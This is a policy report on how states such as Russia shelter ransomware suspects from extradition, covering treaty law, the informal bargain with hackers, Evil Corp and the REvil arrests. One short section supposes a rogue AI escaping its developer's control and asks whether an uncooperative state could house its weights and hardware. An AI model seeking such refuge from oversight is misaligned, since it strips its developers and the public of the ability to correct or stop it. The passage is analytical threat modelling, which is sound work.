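# Safe-haven states, arrests of ransomware suspects abroad, and whether a rogue AI could find a similar refuge

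## Extradition, and why some suspects cannot be extradited

Ransomware is malicious software that locks the files on a victim's computers. The criminals behind it demand payment to unlock them, and often threaten to publish data they copied during the attack. They can easily attack victims in other countries, but police generally have no powers abroad, so an American agent who wants a man in Moscow arrested has to ask the Russian authorities to do it. US prosecutors can therefore identify a ransomware suspect, charge him publicly and then wait years for an arrest while he lives openly in his home town.

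Maxim Yakubets, whom US prosecutors have indicted as the leader of the cybercrime group Evil Corp, is a well-known example. Gray (2022), in *How Russia Is Isolating Its Own Cybercriminals*, counted him among several indicted Russians still at large in Russia in April 2022, and noted that his father-in-law was an agent of the FSB, the Russian security service. Such men can live openly, and Gray describes them posing for photographs with luxury cars, exotic cats and stacks of dollars. Russia is a safe haven for them, meaning a state where a suspect is in practice out of reach of foreign arrest because the state is barred from helping, or is unwilling or unable to help.

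Most ransomware groups divide the work between developers and affiliates, a model known as ransomware-as-a-service. The developers write and update the program and usually run the websites on which victims negotiate and pay. Affiliates break into a company's network, or buy access from someone who already has, then install the ransomware and keep a share of the ransom. This division complicates police work because a group's developers and affiliates may never have met and may live in different countries, each with its own extradition law. If police arrest one affiliate on holiday, the developers can go on supplying the others.

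### How an extradition to the United States proceeds

Extradition is the formal surrender of a person by one state to another for trial or punishment. An American case often starts in secret, with a grand jury approving an indictment that the court seals until an arrest. A suspect who does not know about the charge has no particular reason to stop travelling. Once prosecutors publish his name, perhaps to warn victims or put pressure on his government, he knows to avoid countries that might extradite him.

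US prosecutors must send any request for an arrest abroad through the Office of International Affairs, a unit of the Justice Department in Washington. If the office knows where the suspect is, it can send a request directly to that state. Otherwise, it can use a red notice, an Interpol request to police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest a person. The US Department of Justice's *International Extradition And Related Matters*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, describes a red notice as the closest thing in use to an international arrest warrant. Prosecutors can also restrict a notice to the countries they expect the suspect to visit. Each state decides what force a red notice has. Many will arrest on the notice alone, while others require a request under a treaty first.

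In urgent cases, one state can ask another to detain a suspect before the full extradition papers arrive, which is called provisional arrest. After the arrest, the United States has between 30 days and three months, depending on the treaty, to deliver the formal request; an older edition of the US Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* gives 40 to 60 days as the common range. If the papers come late, the suspect goes free. The file usually contains a prosecutor's affidavit setting out the facts, the text of the relevant laws, the indictment and arrest warrant, and evidence of the crime and of the suspect's identity, such as a photograph and fingerprints. Translation alone can take three weeks. Because time is short and lawyers can contest an extradition even over a typing error, the US Department of Justice prefers to prepare the full request first when the suspect seems unlikely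 to flee.

The US embassy then hands the file to the foreign government, usually the foreign ministry, which passes it to a court. The judges examine whether the request satisfies the treaty and their own country's law, and leave the question of guilt to the American court. The US prosecutor does not appear before them, and so has to make the argument in the written affidavit. Suspects have few defences on the facts, but they can raise procedural objections and appeal. The department's manual does not estimate how long this takes.

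In many countries, a minister makes the final decision on extradition after the courts have allowed it, so politics can still affect the outcome. When a foreign state asks the United States for a suspect, an American judge certifies only that the law permits the extradition, and the Secretary of State decides whether to surrender him. When the United States makes the request and the other country agrees, US marshals usually fly out to collect the suspect. The American court may then ordinarily try him only for the offences for which he was surrendered, unless the surrendering state consents to more.

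### Treaties and dual criminality

Many extradition requests would fail long before a hearing, so prosecutors never send them. The first obstacle is the lack of a treaty. The United States has extradition treaties with over a hundred countries, according to the Congressional Research Service, but has none with many others, including Russia. Some countries surrender people without a treaty, but most of these want a promise of the same in return. The United States can rarely promise this, because its law generally permits extradition only under a treaty.

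A second condition is dual criminality, which means that the conduct must be a crime in both states. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, adopted in Budapest in 2001, applies its extradition rules only to offences for which both states' laws allow at least a year in prison. Article 63 of Russia's constitution similarly bars the extradition of anyone, Russian or foreign, for acts that are not crimes under Russian law. Dual criminality is seldom the obstacle in ransomware cases, because nearly every country punishes hacking and extortion.

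### The nationality bar

Citizenship is a much harder obstacle where a state has a nationality bar, a rule against extraditing its own citizens. Under Article 61 of *The Constitution of the Russian Federation*, a citizen "may not be deported out of Russia or extradited to another state". The article makes no exception for serious crimes or for states that have an extradition treaty with Russia, so a new agreement with the United States would not by itself allow Russia to extradite its citizens there.

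Ukraine, whose police and courts have far better relations with the United States, has practically the same rule. Article 25 of the *Constitution of Ukraine* (Verkhovna Rada, 1996, English text) provides that no citizen may be "expelled beyond the borders of Ukraine or surrendered to another State". Countries outside the former Soviet Union have such bars too. In a House of Lords exchange recorded in Hansard (1995), the British minister Baroness Chalker said that Russia's Article 61 was "not an unusual position to take" and that many of Britain's EU partners had similar provisions. A nationality bar is therefore weak evidence that a state wants to protect criminals.

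The bar also binds only the suspect's own state. A Ukrainian in Poland or a Russian in Thailand is a foreigner there, and the local court applies its own law and treaties. For example, the United States announced charges on the same day against two men accused of separate attacks with the ransomware REvil. The Ukrainian accused of the attack on the software company Kaseya had crossed into Poland, where police arrested him. The other man, a Russian, stayed in Russia. The Ukrainian and Russian constitutions promise citizens the state's protection abroad, but a consul has no power to stop an arrest.

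This is why American prosecutors watch for suspects to travel, and they may also try to get a suspect to do so. The US Department of Justice uses the word "lure" for a trick that draws a suspect out of his refuge, which can be as simple as an invitation to a party. Prosecutors need approval from the department's Criminal Division to use one, partly because some states refuse to extradite a person who was tricked into coming, and some regard a lure from their territory as a violation of their sovereignty. If the suspect is a foreigner in the country where he is staying, the United States can instead ask that country to deport him, which avoids the extradition procedure.

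### The duty to consider prosecution at home

A state that refuses to extradite a citizen can still put that person on trial. International lawyers have long treated such trials as the natural counterpart to the rule against extraditing citizens, and two cybercrime treaties require them.

The Budapest Convention is the older of the two. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drew it up, but states outside Europe may also join. Article 24 applies when a state refuses extradition solely because of the person's nationality or because it considers that it has jurisdiction itself. If the requesting state asks, the refusing state must submit the case to its own prosecuting authorities, who must handle it as they would any comparable offence under their law. The refusing state must also report the final outcome.

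The second treaty is the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime. In the text available from the Council of the European Union, Article 37 imposes a similar duty when a state refuses extradition solely because of nationality, and adds that the state must submit the case "without undue delay". The two governments must also cooperate on evidence. The paragraph that sets out this duty does not require the state to report the outcome, as the Budapest Convention does. Article 37 also allows a state to send its citizen abroad for trial on condition that he returns to serve the sentence, if its law permits this and the other state agrees. Some countries already use this compromise.

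Neither treaty overrides a nationality bar, because both leave extradition subject to the conditions in the requested state's own law. Neither guarantees a trial. If a state refuses to extradite a suspect because of nationality, it must put the case before its own prosecutors when the requesting state asks, but they may decide, in good faith or otherwise, that the evidence is too thin. The US Department of Justice warns its prosecutors that asking another country to prosecute can be slow and expensive, that some countries prosecute their citizens only for certain foreign offences, and that asking may undercut American efforts to persuade the other country to drop its nationality bar. A useful request also means handing over evidence that reveals something about how investigators found the suspect, which is a drawback when relations are bad.

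These duties currently have no effect for Russian suspects. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, reports in *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026) that 82 countries, including the United States, have joined the Budapest Convention, and that Russia was the only Council of Europe member that never signed it. Russian officials objected that one of its articles infringed their country's sovereignty, but a former secretary of the convention's committee has argued that they misread the article. Russia then drafted a replacement and promoted it at the United Nations. The UN convention is a much-altered version of that draft.

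That convention is not yet in force. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, and it takes effect on the ninetieth day after the fortieth ratification. On 4 December 2026, Propp (2026) counted 96 signatories and three ratifications in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Russia signed on the first day, 25 October 2025. Meduza reported in August 2026 that the Russian government planned to send the text to parliament for ratification by the end of the year, with reservations whose content was still unknown.

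The United States has not signed the convention. Unless it joins, Russian ratification would create no duty towards American prosecutors. Even if it joined, the effect would be modest, because the convention allows, but does not require, a state that needs a treaty for extradition to use the convention as one. Azerbaijan has declared that it will do so, and Vietnam will do so only with states that do the same. The United States has a settled policy against it. According to a guide to US extradition law on the legal site Mondaq, Washington does not extradite to a country on the basis of a multilateral convention alone, so a Russian government that wanted reciprocity would gain little from US membership.

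Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on rules of procedure for the conference that will oversee the convention. The main dispute was over the role of non-governmental organisations. Several states have already proposed a protocol that would add offences, and Russia's draft includes extremism and public disorder. The European Union, Britain and others first want proof of a gap in existing law. Adding offences would not remove the nationality bar to extradition.

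### Barred, unwilling or unable

Legal rules are only part of what protects a suspect, and a state can be a safe haven for three different reasons.

A state is barred from helping when its own law forbids it. The main example is a law against extraditing the state's own citizens, but some countries also cannot extradite anyone without a treaty. A state is unwilling when it could lawfully help but chooses not to, because it is hostile to the requesting state, its officials profit from the crime, or the suspect is useful to it. A state is unable when it would help but lacks the means. Its police may not have the skills to trace a hacker, or the government may not control the territory where he lives.

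Article 61 of Russia's constitution bars the government from extraditing Yakubets to the United States, but it does not prevent a Russian prosecutor from charging him in Moscow. The FSB showed that it can find ransomware suspects when it wants to by arresting members of the group REvil in January 2022. Yakubets's freedom at home is therefore better explained by unwillingness than by inability, and specifically by an informal tolerance for criminals who attack only foreign targets. Ukraine has an equally strict bar on extradition, but a suspect there cannot count on the same tolerance from the local police. Training and equipment can help a state that is unable to prosecute, while an unwilling state has to see some advantage in changing its policy.

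### The same question for machines

Some of this reasoning may also apply to artificial intelligence (AI). A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and anyone else entitled to control it. It would need compute and a copy of its weights to keep operating. Compute is the specialised chips, power and networks needed to run or train an AI model. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The host state is the state where the computers are located.

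An AI system has no citizenship, so a nationality bar would not protect it. But extradition law deals only with persons, so a foreign government would instead have to ask the host state to search the premises and seize the machines. The UN convention provides for such requests between its parties in criminal investigations, but a state may refuse if it believes the search would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. It is also unclear who the suspect would be if no human were directing the system.

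A state's unwillingness or inability to act could therefore still protect a rogue AI, even though the bar on extraditing nationals could not. Copies of the same weights can sit in several countries at once, which a human fugitive cannot do. But a fugitive can live unnoticed in a rented flat, while a large AI model needs hardware that somebody has to buy, house and supply with electricity. Whether an uncooperative state could keep a rogue AI nearly as safe as Russia has kept Yakubets depends on how much the need for hardware exposes the AI.

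## What Russia offers its cybercriminals, and on what terms

Russia can try hackers under its own laws. Article 273 of its criminal code punishes people who create or use malicious software, and prosecutors do bring such cases. In November 2026 a Moscow court began the trial of three developers of Meduza Stealer, a program that steals data from infected computers. The alleged victims include a gas supplier in Cherkessk and a pharmacy chain in Astrakhan, according to *«Медуза» в законе* (Ярмула, 2026), an article in the newspaper Izvestia.

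Russia will also pursue a suspect abroad. Alexander Zverev led a group that supplied personal data, some of it from the databases of the Interior Ministry and mobile phone companies. He fled when investigators opened a case, but Indonesia arrested him in 2022 and extradited him. According to *Вступил в силу приговор лидеру киберпреступников на Кубани* (Нейжмак, 2026), an appeal court set his sentence at seven years and ten months, and he must repay the 2.2 million roubles that his extradition cost.

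Both cases involved Russian victims. Russian prosecutors seldom bring charges when the victims are abroad, although Article 61 of the constitution bars extradition but not a trial in Russia.

### The informal bargain

Researchers usually describe an informal bargain between the Russian authorities and cybercriminals. Nobody has published its terms, so outsiders infer them from what hackers say and who ends up in court. Justin Sherman, who runs a research firm in Washington, gives one version in DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back*. He says hackers are expected to focus on foreign targets, avoid undermining the Kremlin's foreign policy, and respond when the government asks for something. Many also pay officials for protection, which Russians call a *krysha*, or roof.

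The best-known rule is that hackers must not attack Russian targets. Bajak (2021), in *The Kremlin is providing a safe harbor for ransomware*, quotes Karen Kazaryan, the head of an industry-backed research institute in Moscow: "If you steal something from Americans, that's fine." Sherman notes that most Russian malware is built to avoid damaging Russian systems, for example by skipping computers that use the Russian language.

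The victims that ransomware groups name on their websites fit this pattern. IntelFusions' *Extortion crew hits Russian firms and flags who paid* (2026) counted 7,576 such claims over twelve months, of which roughly two dozen (0.3%) concerned Russia. Of the 83 groups with at least ten claims, only one listed Russia more often than any other country. These counts are a rough guide, because the groups choose what to post. Russian companies do suffer ransomware attacks, some from groups with no interest in Moscow's goodwill. *New pro-Ukraine hacker group targets Russian companies with custom ransomware* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes VantaCore, a group that had hit at least seven victims by September 2026, with demands reaching millions of dollars.

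The list of forbidden targets seems to have grown. Ransomware groups commonly tell their affiliates not to attack the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study by the American cyber intelligence company Recorded Future, found that since May 2024 operators had also blocked attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. Yet the study also ranks India seventh in the world for 2024, with 100 victims named on extortion websites. Either some groups ignored the rule or it came too late to affect that year's figures.

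Some hackers also work for the security services. Dmitri Alperovitch, a former chief technical officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told Bajak that the Kremlin sometimes lets arrested hackers choose between prison and working for the state. Hackers may also commit crimes for their own profit while working for the state. After the 2014 theft of data from more than 500 million Yahoo accounts, US prosecutors charged two FSB officers and two other men, one of whom allegedly also used the stolen data to enrich himself. One of the officers worked in the FSB office that cooperates with the FBI on computer crime.

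Payments are harder to document because neither side has a reason to talk about them. Recorded Future considers it most likely that Russian cybercriminals pay the security services for protection. Bribes occasionally come to light. In January 2025, the Russian government seized $10 million in Bitcoin from a former member of the Investigative Committee, the federal agency that investigates serious crimes, in a case tied to the leaders of a criminal forum called Infraud.

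### "Dark Covenant 3.0" and the idea of a managed market

Recorded Future's first *Dark Covenant* study, published in 2021, sorted the links between criminals and the Russian state into direct associations, indirect affiliations and tacit agreement. The third, from October 2025, examines how those links held up between May 2024 and September 2025, when Western police put Russian-speaking groups under unusual pressure.

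Much of that pressure came from Operation Endgame, which Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced in May 2024. Police first targeted loaders, the programs criminals use to install ransomware on a victim's network, and later went after other suppliers, including money launderers. They seized servers, published videos aimed at individuals and put suspects on the EU's most-wanted list.

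The study relies heavily on leaked chats to describe the relationship between the hackers and the state, including some from Conti, a ransomware group, and Trickbot, the gang whose members developed Conti's software. In one exchange, a senior member known as "Professor" provided a list for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, to review. He also knew that contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, wanted information about COVID-19. Recorded Future could not tell whether he was their informant or was bribing them to avoid arrest.

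Other messages suggest that Conti's members targeted people at Bellingcat, a group that investigates Russian intelligence operations, on behalf of the FSB. In July 2020 Conti also broke into Academi, an American military contractor, and the Russian government seems to have received some of the files. It is unclear whether an official ordered the break-in or the hackers acted out of patriotism. German authorities say that Trickbot's leader, Vitalii Kovalev, also led Conti. In chats from another ransomware group, Black Basta, a malware developer claimed that Kovalev had links to the FSB.

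The study then compares what happened to different suspects. In July 2024, Russian media reported the arrest of the Trickbot member Fyodor Andreev, two months after German police had put him on their wanted list. In September, Russian authorities detained a Conti member known as "Bio" for an unknown period. The largest operation, on 2 October, targeted the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex and the payment system UAPS. Russian authorities detained 96 people, according to the online journal Geopolitical Monitor. Six days before the operation, the United States had sanctioned Cryptex and its operator, Sergei Ivanov, alleging that his services had laundered more than a billion dollars. Russian investigators seized about $16 million in roubles, and Ivanov was still in pre-trial detention in December.

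German police announced in 2025 that Kovalev and three other Trickbot members were on the EU's most-wanted list, but Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of them.

The company concludes that Russia has replaced blanket tolerance with a "managed market". In its view, Moscow can sacrifice money launderers when foreign pressure rises because they provide little intelligence, while it keeps hackers who can steal useful documents, and an occasional arrest reminds the others that their freedom depends on the state. It cites the speed of the Cryptex raids as evidence. It doubts investigators could have built a case against about a hundred people in several regions within a week, and infers that they had been watching the business for some time.

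This is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is weaker than the study's confident language suggests. Recorded Future describes such events as "indicators, not dispositive proof". A hacker may exaggerate his connections to impress affiliates or frighten rivals, so claiming in a chat to have a protector doesn't show that he had one. The absence of reported arrests is also weak evidence, because the chats mention detentions that the press never reported. Of the eight events in the study's timeline of Russian enforcement, the company directly links only Andreev's arrest and the Cryptex raids to Operation Endgame.

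The theory can also explain almost any outcome, because one can say afterwards that a hacker was expendable if Russia arrested him and useful if it didn't. A proper test would require knowing how useful each man was before anyone decided whether to arrest him, and outsiders rarely know this.

Light sentences are similarly hard to interpret. Russian courts can be lenient in less political cases too, so the lenient treatment of REvil members may not be a signal, as Recorded Future takes it to be, that hackers who spare Russia have little to fear. Нейжмак (2026), in *Суд вынес приговор второму фигуранту громкого дела хакеров на Кубани*, reports on two men in Krasnodar who took over other people's devices and made purchases at the victims' expense. The regional FSB caught them, but neither went to prison; one received 20 months of restricted liberty and the other received two years.

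### Evil Corp and a well-connected father-in-law

The most detailed public account of Russian protection is about Evil Corp, the group led by Maxim Yakubets. *Evil Corp* (2024), a short history by Britain's National Crime Agency, describes a family business run from offices in Moscow that included two cafés. Yakubets brought in his brother, two cousins and his father, who had long-standing ties to money laundering. The group extorted at least $300 million.

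Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, is a former high-ranking official of Vympel, a secretive FSB unit. Britain's National Crime Agency says he helped Evil Corp build relationships with Russian intelligence officials, who before 2019 assigned it cyberattacks and espionage operations against NATO allies. According to the US charges that Bajak cites, Yakubets had been working for the FSB since 2017. The US Treasury said he was also seeking a licence to handle classified information.

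In December 2019 the United States indicted Yakubets and imposed sanctions on the group. Benderskiy then arranged security for its senior members and used his influence to keep the Russian authorities from pursuing them, according to the National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024). A notice from the Government of Jersey (2024) gives Britain's official reasons for sanctioning him, which refer to "political and physical protection". The family tie was already public in 2019, but RFE/RL's *U.S., British Authorities Publicly Link Ex-FSB Officer To Notorious Russian Ransomware Group* notes that the two governments had not previously linked Benderskiy to the group in public.

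These claims rest on police intelligence, private companies' reporting and open sources, and no court has tested them. They are still more specific than most of what is known about Conti, because they include the protector's name and what he did. It is unclear from them whether Russia was protecting a useful hacker, a powerful man was looking after his son-in-law, or both.

The group was protected from arrest, but after the sanctions it had more trouble collecting ransoms. Members abandoned online accounts and restricted their movements, and some later switched to ransomware from other groups, such as LockBit. Even so, one attack with a new program brought in $40 million, the largest known ransom payment at the time.

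### An FSB officer goes to prison

Grigory Tsaregorodtsev ran an FSB counterintelligence department in Perm, a city near the Ural Mountains. In 2016 he discovered a group of local hackers and asked them for a bribe. Their protection cost $1.7 million, according to Sherman. The arrangement ended in February 2022, when the Interior Ministry's computer crime department arrested six of the hackers for selling stolen payment card data. They told investigators about Tsaregorodtsev.

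A court sentenced Tsaregorodtsev to nine years in prison, fined him 320 million roubles (about $3.5 million) and stripped him of his rank of major. His assets had included 100 gold bars. His lawyers argued that he had committed fraud rather than bribery, because he had failed to provide the protection he sold.

The hackers sold data stolen from Americans and paid an FSB officer, but the police arrested them anyway, so the case does not fit the simple version of the bargain. Sherman considers several explanations for the arrests. The US government, which had contacted Russian police about the scheme, may have negotiated them. Russian customers were apparently also using the shops to hide purchases from financial regulators, which may have annoyed the Interior Ministry. Or the Kremlin may have wanted some minor criminals arrested to show that it opposes hacking.

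None of this explains why the officer also went to prison. Sherman suggests that the FSB gave him up to preserve confidence in its protection business, since other hackers might stop paying if an officer could take their money, fail to protect them and go unpunished. He presents this as plausible rather than proven, and rivalry between the two agencies would explain the facts about as well.

In 2022 Russia imprisoned 21 members of a hacking group called Lurk. One of them had published material indicating that the FSB recruited them to break into the US Democratic Party's systems, but the authorities took no public action against the officers supposedly involved. Helping Americans, by contrast, can bring a long prison sentence. Sergei Mikhailov, a senior officer in the FSB's cyber centre, was given 22 years for treason in 2019, in a case about information that had reached an American researcher.

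### Mikhail Matveev

Mikhail Matveev, known online as Wazawaka, was unusually open about relying on the bargain. In January 2021 he advised readers of a Russian-language crime forum not to go abroad, writing, "Love your country, and you will always get away with everything," according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024), an American cybercrime news site. The United States indicted him in May 2023 on charges that included attacking the Washington police in 2021, and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his capture. His account on X later showed a T-shirt printed with his wanted poster.

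In late November 2024 Russian authorities announced that they had charged an unnamed 32-year-old under Article 273 over malware he had allegedly written that January to extort businesses. The state news agency RIA Novosti, citing anonymous sources, identified him as Matveev. The official summary did not mention the American accusations. The maximum penalty is four years in prison, according to The Record's *Ransomware suspect Wazawaka reportedly arrested by Russia*. A security researcher said Matveev had confirmed the charge, paid two fines, lost a substantial amount of cryptocurrency and left custody on bail, but The Record could not verify this. No court appears to have announced a verdict since.

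The security company Intel 471 suspected a shakedown by officials in Kaliningrad, the Russian region on the Baltic coast, who knew that a local criminal had tens of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. If so, Matveev might pay and return to work. He may instead have broken the rules, since he had boasted of stealing accounts from drug dealers on darknet markets. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct, and neither requires an order from the Kremlin.

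Such arrests may also have personal motives. In 2024 Russian police arrested Aleksandr Ermakov and Mikhail Shefel over the SugarLocker ransomware. Australia had sanctioned Ermakov for stealing the data of nearly 10 million customers of the health insurer Medibank, but a Russian court gave him two years' probation in the SugarLocker case. Shefel told KrebsOnSecurity that he was arrested in revenge for reporting his former boss's son to the police. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and a court soon declared him insane and ordered treatment.

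### The March 2026 law on foreign fighters

Article 61 protects only Russian citizens. On 8 March 2026 Russia published a law that extends similar protection to some foreigners. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Bans Extradition of Foreign Nationals Who Fought in Its Army* (2026), the law covers foreign and stateless people who serve or have served in the army under contract and have taken part in combat. Russia may not extradite them for trial or to serve a sentence. The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and parliament's lower house approved it on 26 February, according to TASS's *Duma adopts law on refusing extradition of foreigners who fought* (2026).

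The law amends Article 464 of the Criminal Procedure Code, which lists the grounds for refusing extradition, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Putin approved the refusal to extradite foreigners who served*. News reports differ slightly on who qualifies. As summarized in Bernama's *Putin Signs Law Banning Extradition Of Foreigners Serving In Russian Armed Forces* (2026), the law could also cover people who fight alongside the army without a contract, whereas TASS and The Moscow Times report that a foreigner must both serve under contract and take part in combat.

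None of these accounts mentions a limit on the type of crime. While the bill was pending, Kyiv Post's *Legal Shield for Foreign Fighters* warned that it would make Russia a haven for criminals wanted elsewhere. After Putin signed it, a Ukrainian government body made a similar claim, according to UNN's *Putin signed a law on immunity for foreign mercenaries*. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to describe the law in the worst light, but this reading is consistent with the reported terms.

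A foreign ransomware affiliate could therefore qualify, but he would have to join the army and fight, not just attack Western companies from Moscow. It is less clear whether hacking for a military unit would count as combat. For most cybercriminals, the risk of death would far outweigh the protection. The Moscow Times cites an estimate that Russia had recruited around 18,000 foreigners by the end of 2025, of whom at least 3,300, nearly one in five, had died. Foreign recruits can also obtain Russian citizenship through a simplified procedure, after which Article 61 protects them anyway.

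The law should make little difference to American requests, because Russia has no extradition treaty with the United States and can already refuse them. It matters more for requests from countries that Russia normally cooperates with, some of which prosecute their citizens for joining a foreign army. Russian officials could previously choose whether to extradite in those cases, but the law now forbids it.

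Military service can also help a hacker charged in Russia. JURIST's *Russia signs law exempting defendants from criminal liability during military service* (2024) describes a law under which defendants who sign a military contract can have their cases suspended or dropped.

### State direction, corruption or indifference

There is good evidence that the Russian state has directed some hackers. The American indictment over Yahoo and the British account of Evil Corp both describe officials giving criminals work, and the Conti chats suggest the same. But these examples involve a few people with valuable skills or connections. In 2021, Bajak found no indication that the Russian government, unlike North Korea's, benefited directly from ransomware. Sherman also cautions against assuming that the Kremlin organises everything, since hackers often look for patrons themselves.

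Corruption better explains the events in Perm and perhaps Matveev's arrest, and it helps explain why protection sometimes fails. An FSB officer can promise that his department will leave a hacker alone, but he may have no influence over the Interior Ministry or officials in another region. A hacker who becomes visibly rich also gives more people a reason to demand a share.

Indifference may be enough to explain why Russian police leave an ordinary affiliate alone. His victims are abroad, so no Russian company complains to the police, and the investigators who want him work for hostile governments. Police who neglected foreign victims would leave much the same record as police under orders to protect hackers, with many prosecutions over Russian victims and few over foreign ones. But indifference does not explain why Benderskiy intervened for Evil Corp, or why the raids on Cryptex came within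 a week of American sanctions.

Most hackers in Russia probably stay free because the authorities don't care what they do, while a smaller number also pay for protection or have something to offer the state. If so, foreign pressure can get Moscow to arrest particular people, especially those without powerful friends. Ending the haven would be much harder, because Russian police would have to start investigating crimes that do almost no harm to Russia.

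## The arrests of REvil members in Russia, and what came of them

The best-known case of foreign pressure leading to arrests in Russia began in the spring of 2021, when the ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, and caused fuel shortages across the United States. President Biden raised the attack with President Putin when they met in Geneva on 16 June. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021), Biden asked how Putin would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and Putin answered that it would matter.

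Biden also gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure, including energy and water systems, that should be off limits to attack. The two presidents agreed that experts from both countries would discuss what was off limits and follow up on specific cases. Biden said it would be clear within six months to a year whether the arrangement worked.

### The expert channel

Russian and American officials had already begun talking informally after the pipeline attack, according to *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), published by the Russian think tank PIR Center. Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, led the Russian team, and Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser at the White House, led the American one. Two earlier attempts at cooperation had failed. A working group set up in 2013 met once before the conflict over Ukraine ended it, and in 2017 President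 Trump dropped the idea of a joint cybersecurity unit within days of discussing it with Putin.

Zero Day's *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals* traces police cooperation between the two countries back to at least 1994, when the FBI's director signed an agreement with Russia's interior minister in Moscow. Dmitri Alperovitch, a former CrowdStrike executive, told Zero Day that the Russians gradually lost interest in helping, and that the Americans also began asking about hackers who worked with Russian intelligence.

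The new channel had a difficult start. REvil attacked the software company Kaseya over the 4 July weekend, and on 9 July Biden telephoned Putin. Biden told reporters afterwards that he expected Russia to act if the United States provided enough information about who was responsible, even when the state had not sponsored the attack. The Kremlin replied that "the relevant US departments" had sent no requests in the past month, according to the BBC's *Biden vows US action over Russian cyber-attacks*. In a briefing the same day, a US official said Washington had made "multiple specific requests" through official channels (The American Presidency Project, *Background Press Call By Senior Administration Officials*, 2021). Both statements could be literally true if the requests had gone through the White House rather than the Justice Department. Three days later the Kremlin's spokesman said the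 consultations had begun to function.

By September the two countries were again using their 1999 treaty on mutual legal assistance, which had been practically frozen for years. The treaty lets each country ask the other for evidence in criminal cases. PIR Center says that American material then began to arrive and allowed Russia to start acting against Evil Corp, Trickbot and REvil, though it mentions arrests only for REvil. The two countries' computer emergency response teams also resumed contact. In October the two governments jointly proposed a resolution on cybersecurity at the United Nations, where they had promoted rival texts for years.

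### The raids of 14 January 2022

On 14 January 2022 the FSB and the police searched 25 addresses, most of them in and around Moscow and St Petersburg, and detained 14 people. They seized more than 426 million roubles (about $5.5 million), some of it in cryptocurrency, as well as $600,000, €500,000 and 20 luxury cars. The FSB said it had acted at the request of US authorities, who had told it about REvil's leader and his attacks on foreign technology companies. According to Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*, the FSB also claimed to have identified every member of the group and said the group no longer existed.

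REvil was already weak before the raids. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that police from several countries had hacked into its systems the previous year and forced it offline, and that Europol had announced the arrest of seven affiliates in November. The FBI had had access to the group's servers since before the Kaseya attack. The raids therefore removed people who might have started again, but did not stop an active campaign.

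The United States welcomed the arrests within hours. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), a senior official called them "very important steps", credited Biden's diplomacy, and said one of the men arrested was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine at the time, but the official said Washington saw no connection between the arrests and the situation there.

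The American official said that Russia should prosecute the men under its own laws, and a source told the Russian news agency Interfax that Russia would not hand over its citizens, as Euronews (2022) reported. Article 61 of the Russian constitution forbids extraditing citizens. A Moscow court ordered eight of the men held for two months, and The Moscow Times' *Russian Court Remands Hackers in Custody* (2022) put the maximum sentence at seven years. Only those eight stood trial, and none of them was tried for the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

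About a week after the raids, the FSB detained four suspected members of the criminal forum Infraud, including its alleged founder, Andrey Novak, whom the FBI also wanted. The card sellers in Perm were arrested in February. Some commentators dismissed the arrests as propaganda, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Arrests Third Cybercrime Group*.

### A case about payment cards

On the day of the raids, the FSB announced that the suspects had been charged under Article 187 of the criminal code, on the illegal circulation of means of payment, which covers making and selling counterfeit bank cards. The FSB said they had written malicious software, stolen money from foreigners' bank accounts and turned it into cash, partly by buying expensive goods online. The charge did not include locking companies' files and demanding a ransom.

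Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the expert group did not meet again. In April Khramov said Washington had withdrawn and closed the channel, just after Russia proposed joint measures to protect critical infrastructure, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. He later dated the withdrawal to March. The US National Security Council confirmed that the group had not met since the invasion. The day before Khramov's announcement, Russia's deputy interior minister, Sergei Lebedev, had complained that foreign partners were in no hurry to send the information needed to charge the men with other crimes.

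By May the case was close to collapse. The newspaper Kommersant reported that prosecutors could accuse the men only of shopping online with card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States. CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a 'dead end,' Russian media reports* describes how the defence tried to exploit this. One lawyer, Igor Vagin, proposed freeing the men to help the security services against Ukrainian hackers and sending the seized money to occupied eastern Ukraine as humanitarian aid. Another asked Khramov to persuade the prosecutors to drop the case, but Khramov's office refused to interfere. The Moscow analyst Oleg Shakirov warned against reading too much into a lawyer's patriotic appeal, since the men were still in custody.

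Investigators finished their work in early 2023. According to Kommersant's account, translated in *The FBI tried in vain* (Dissent, 2023), each man faced 24 counts involving payment cards. The file contained no identified victims or established damage. The alleged leader, Daniil Puzyrevsky, was also accused of a malware offence under Article 273 because experts had found one malicious program on the seized laptops. By the time of the trial, Ruslan Khansvyarov faced the malware charge too.

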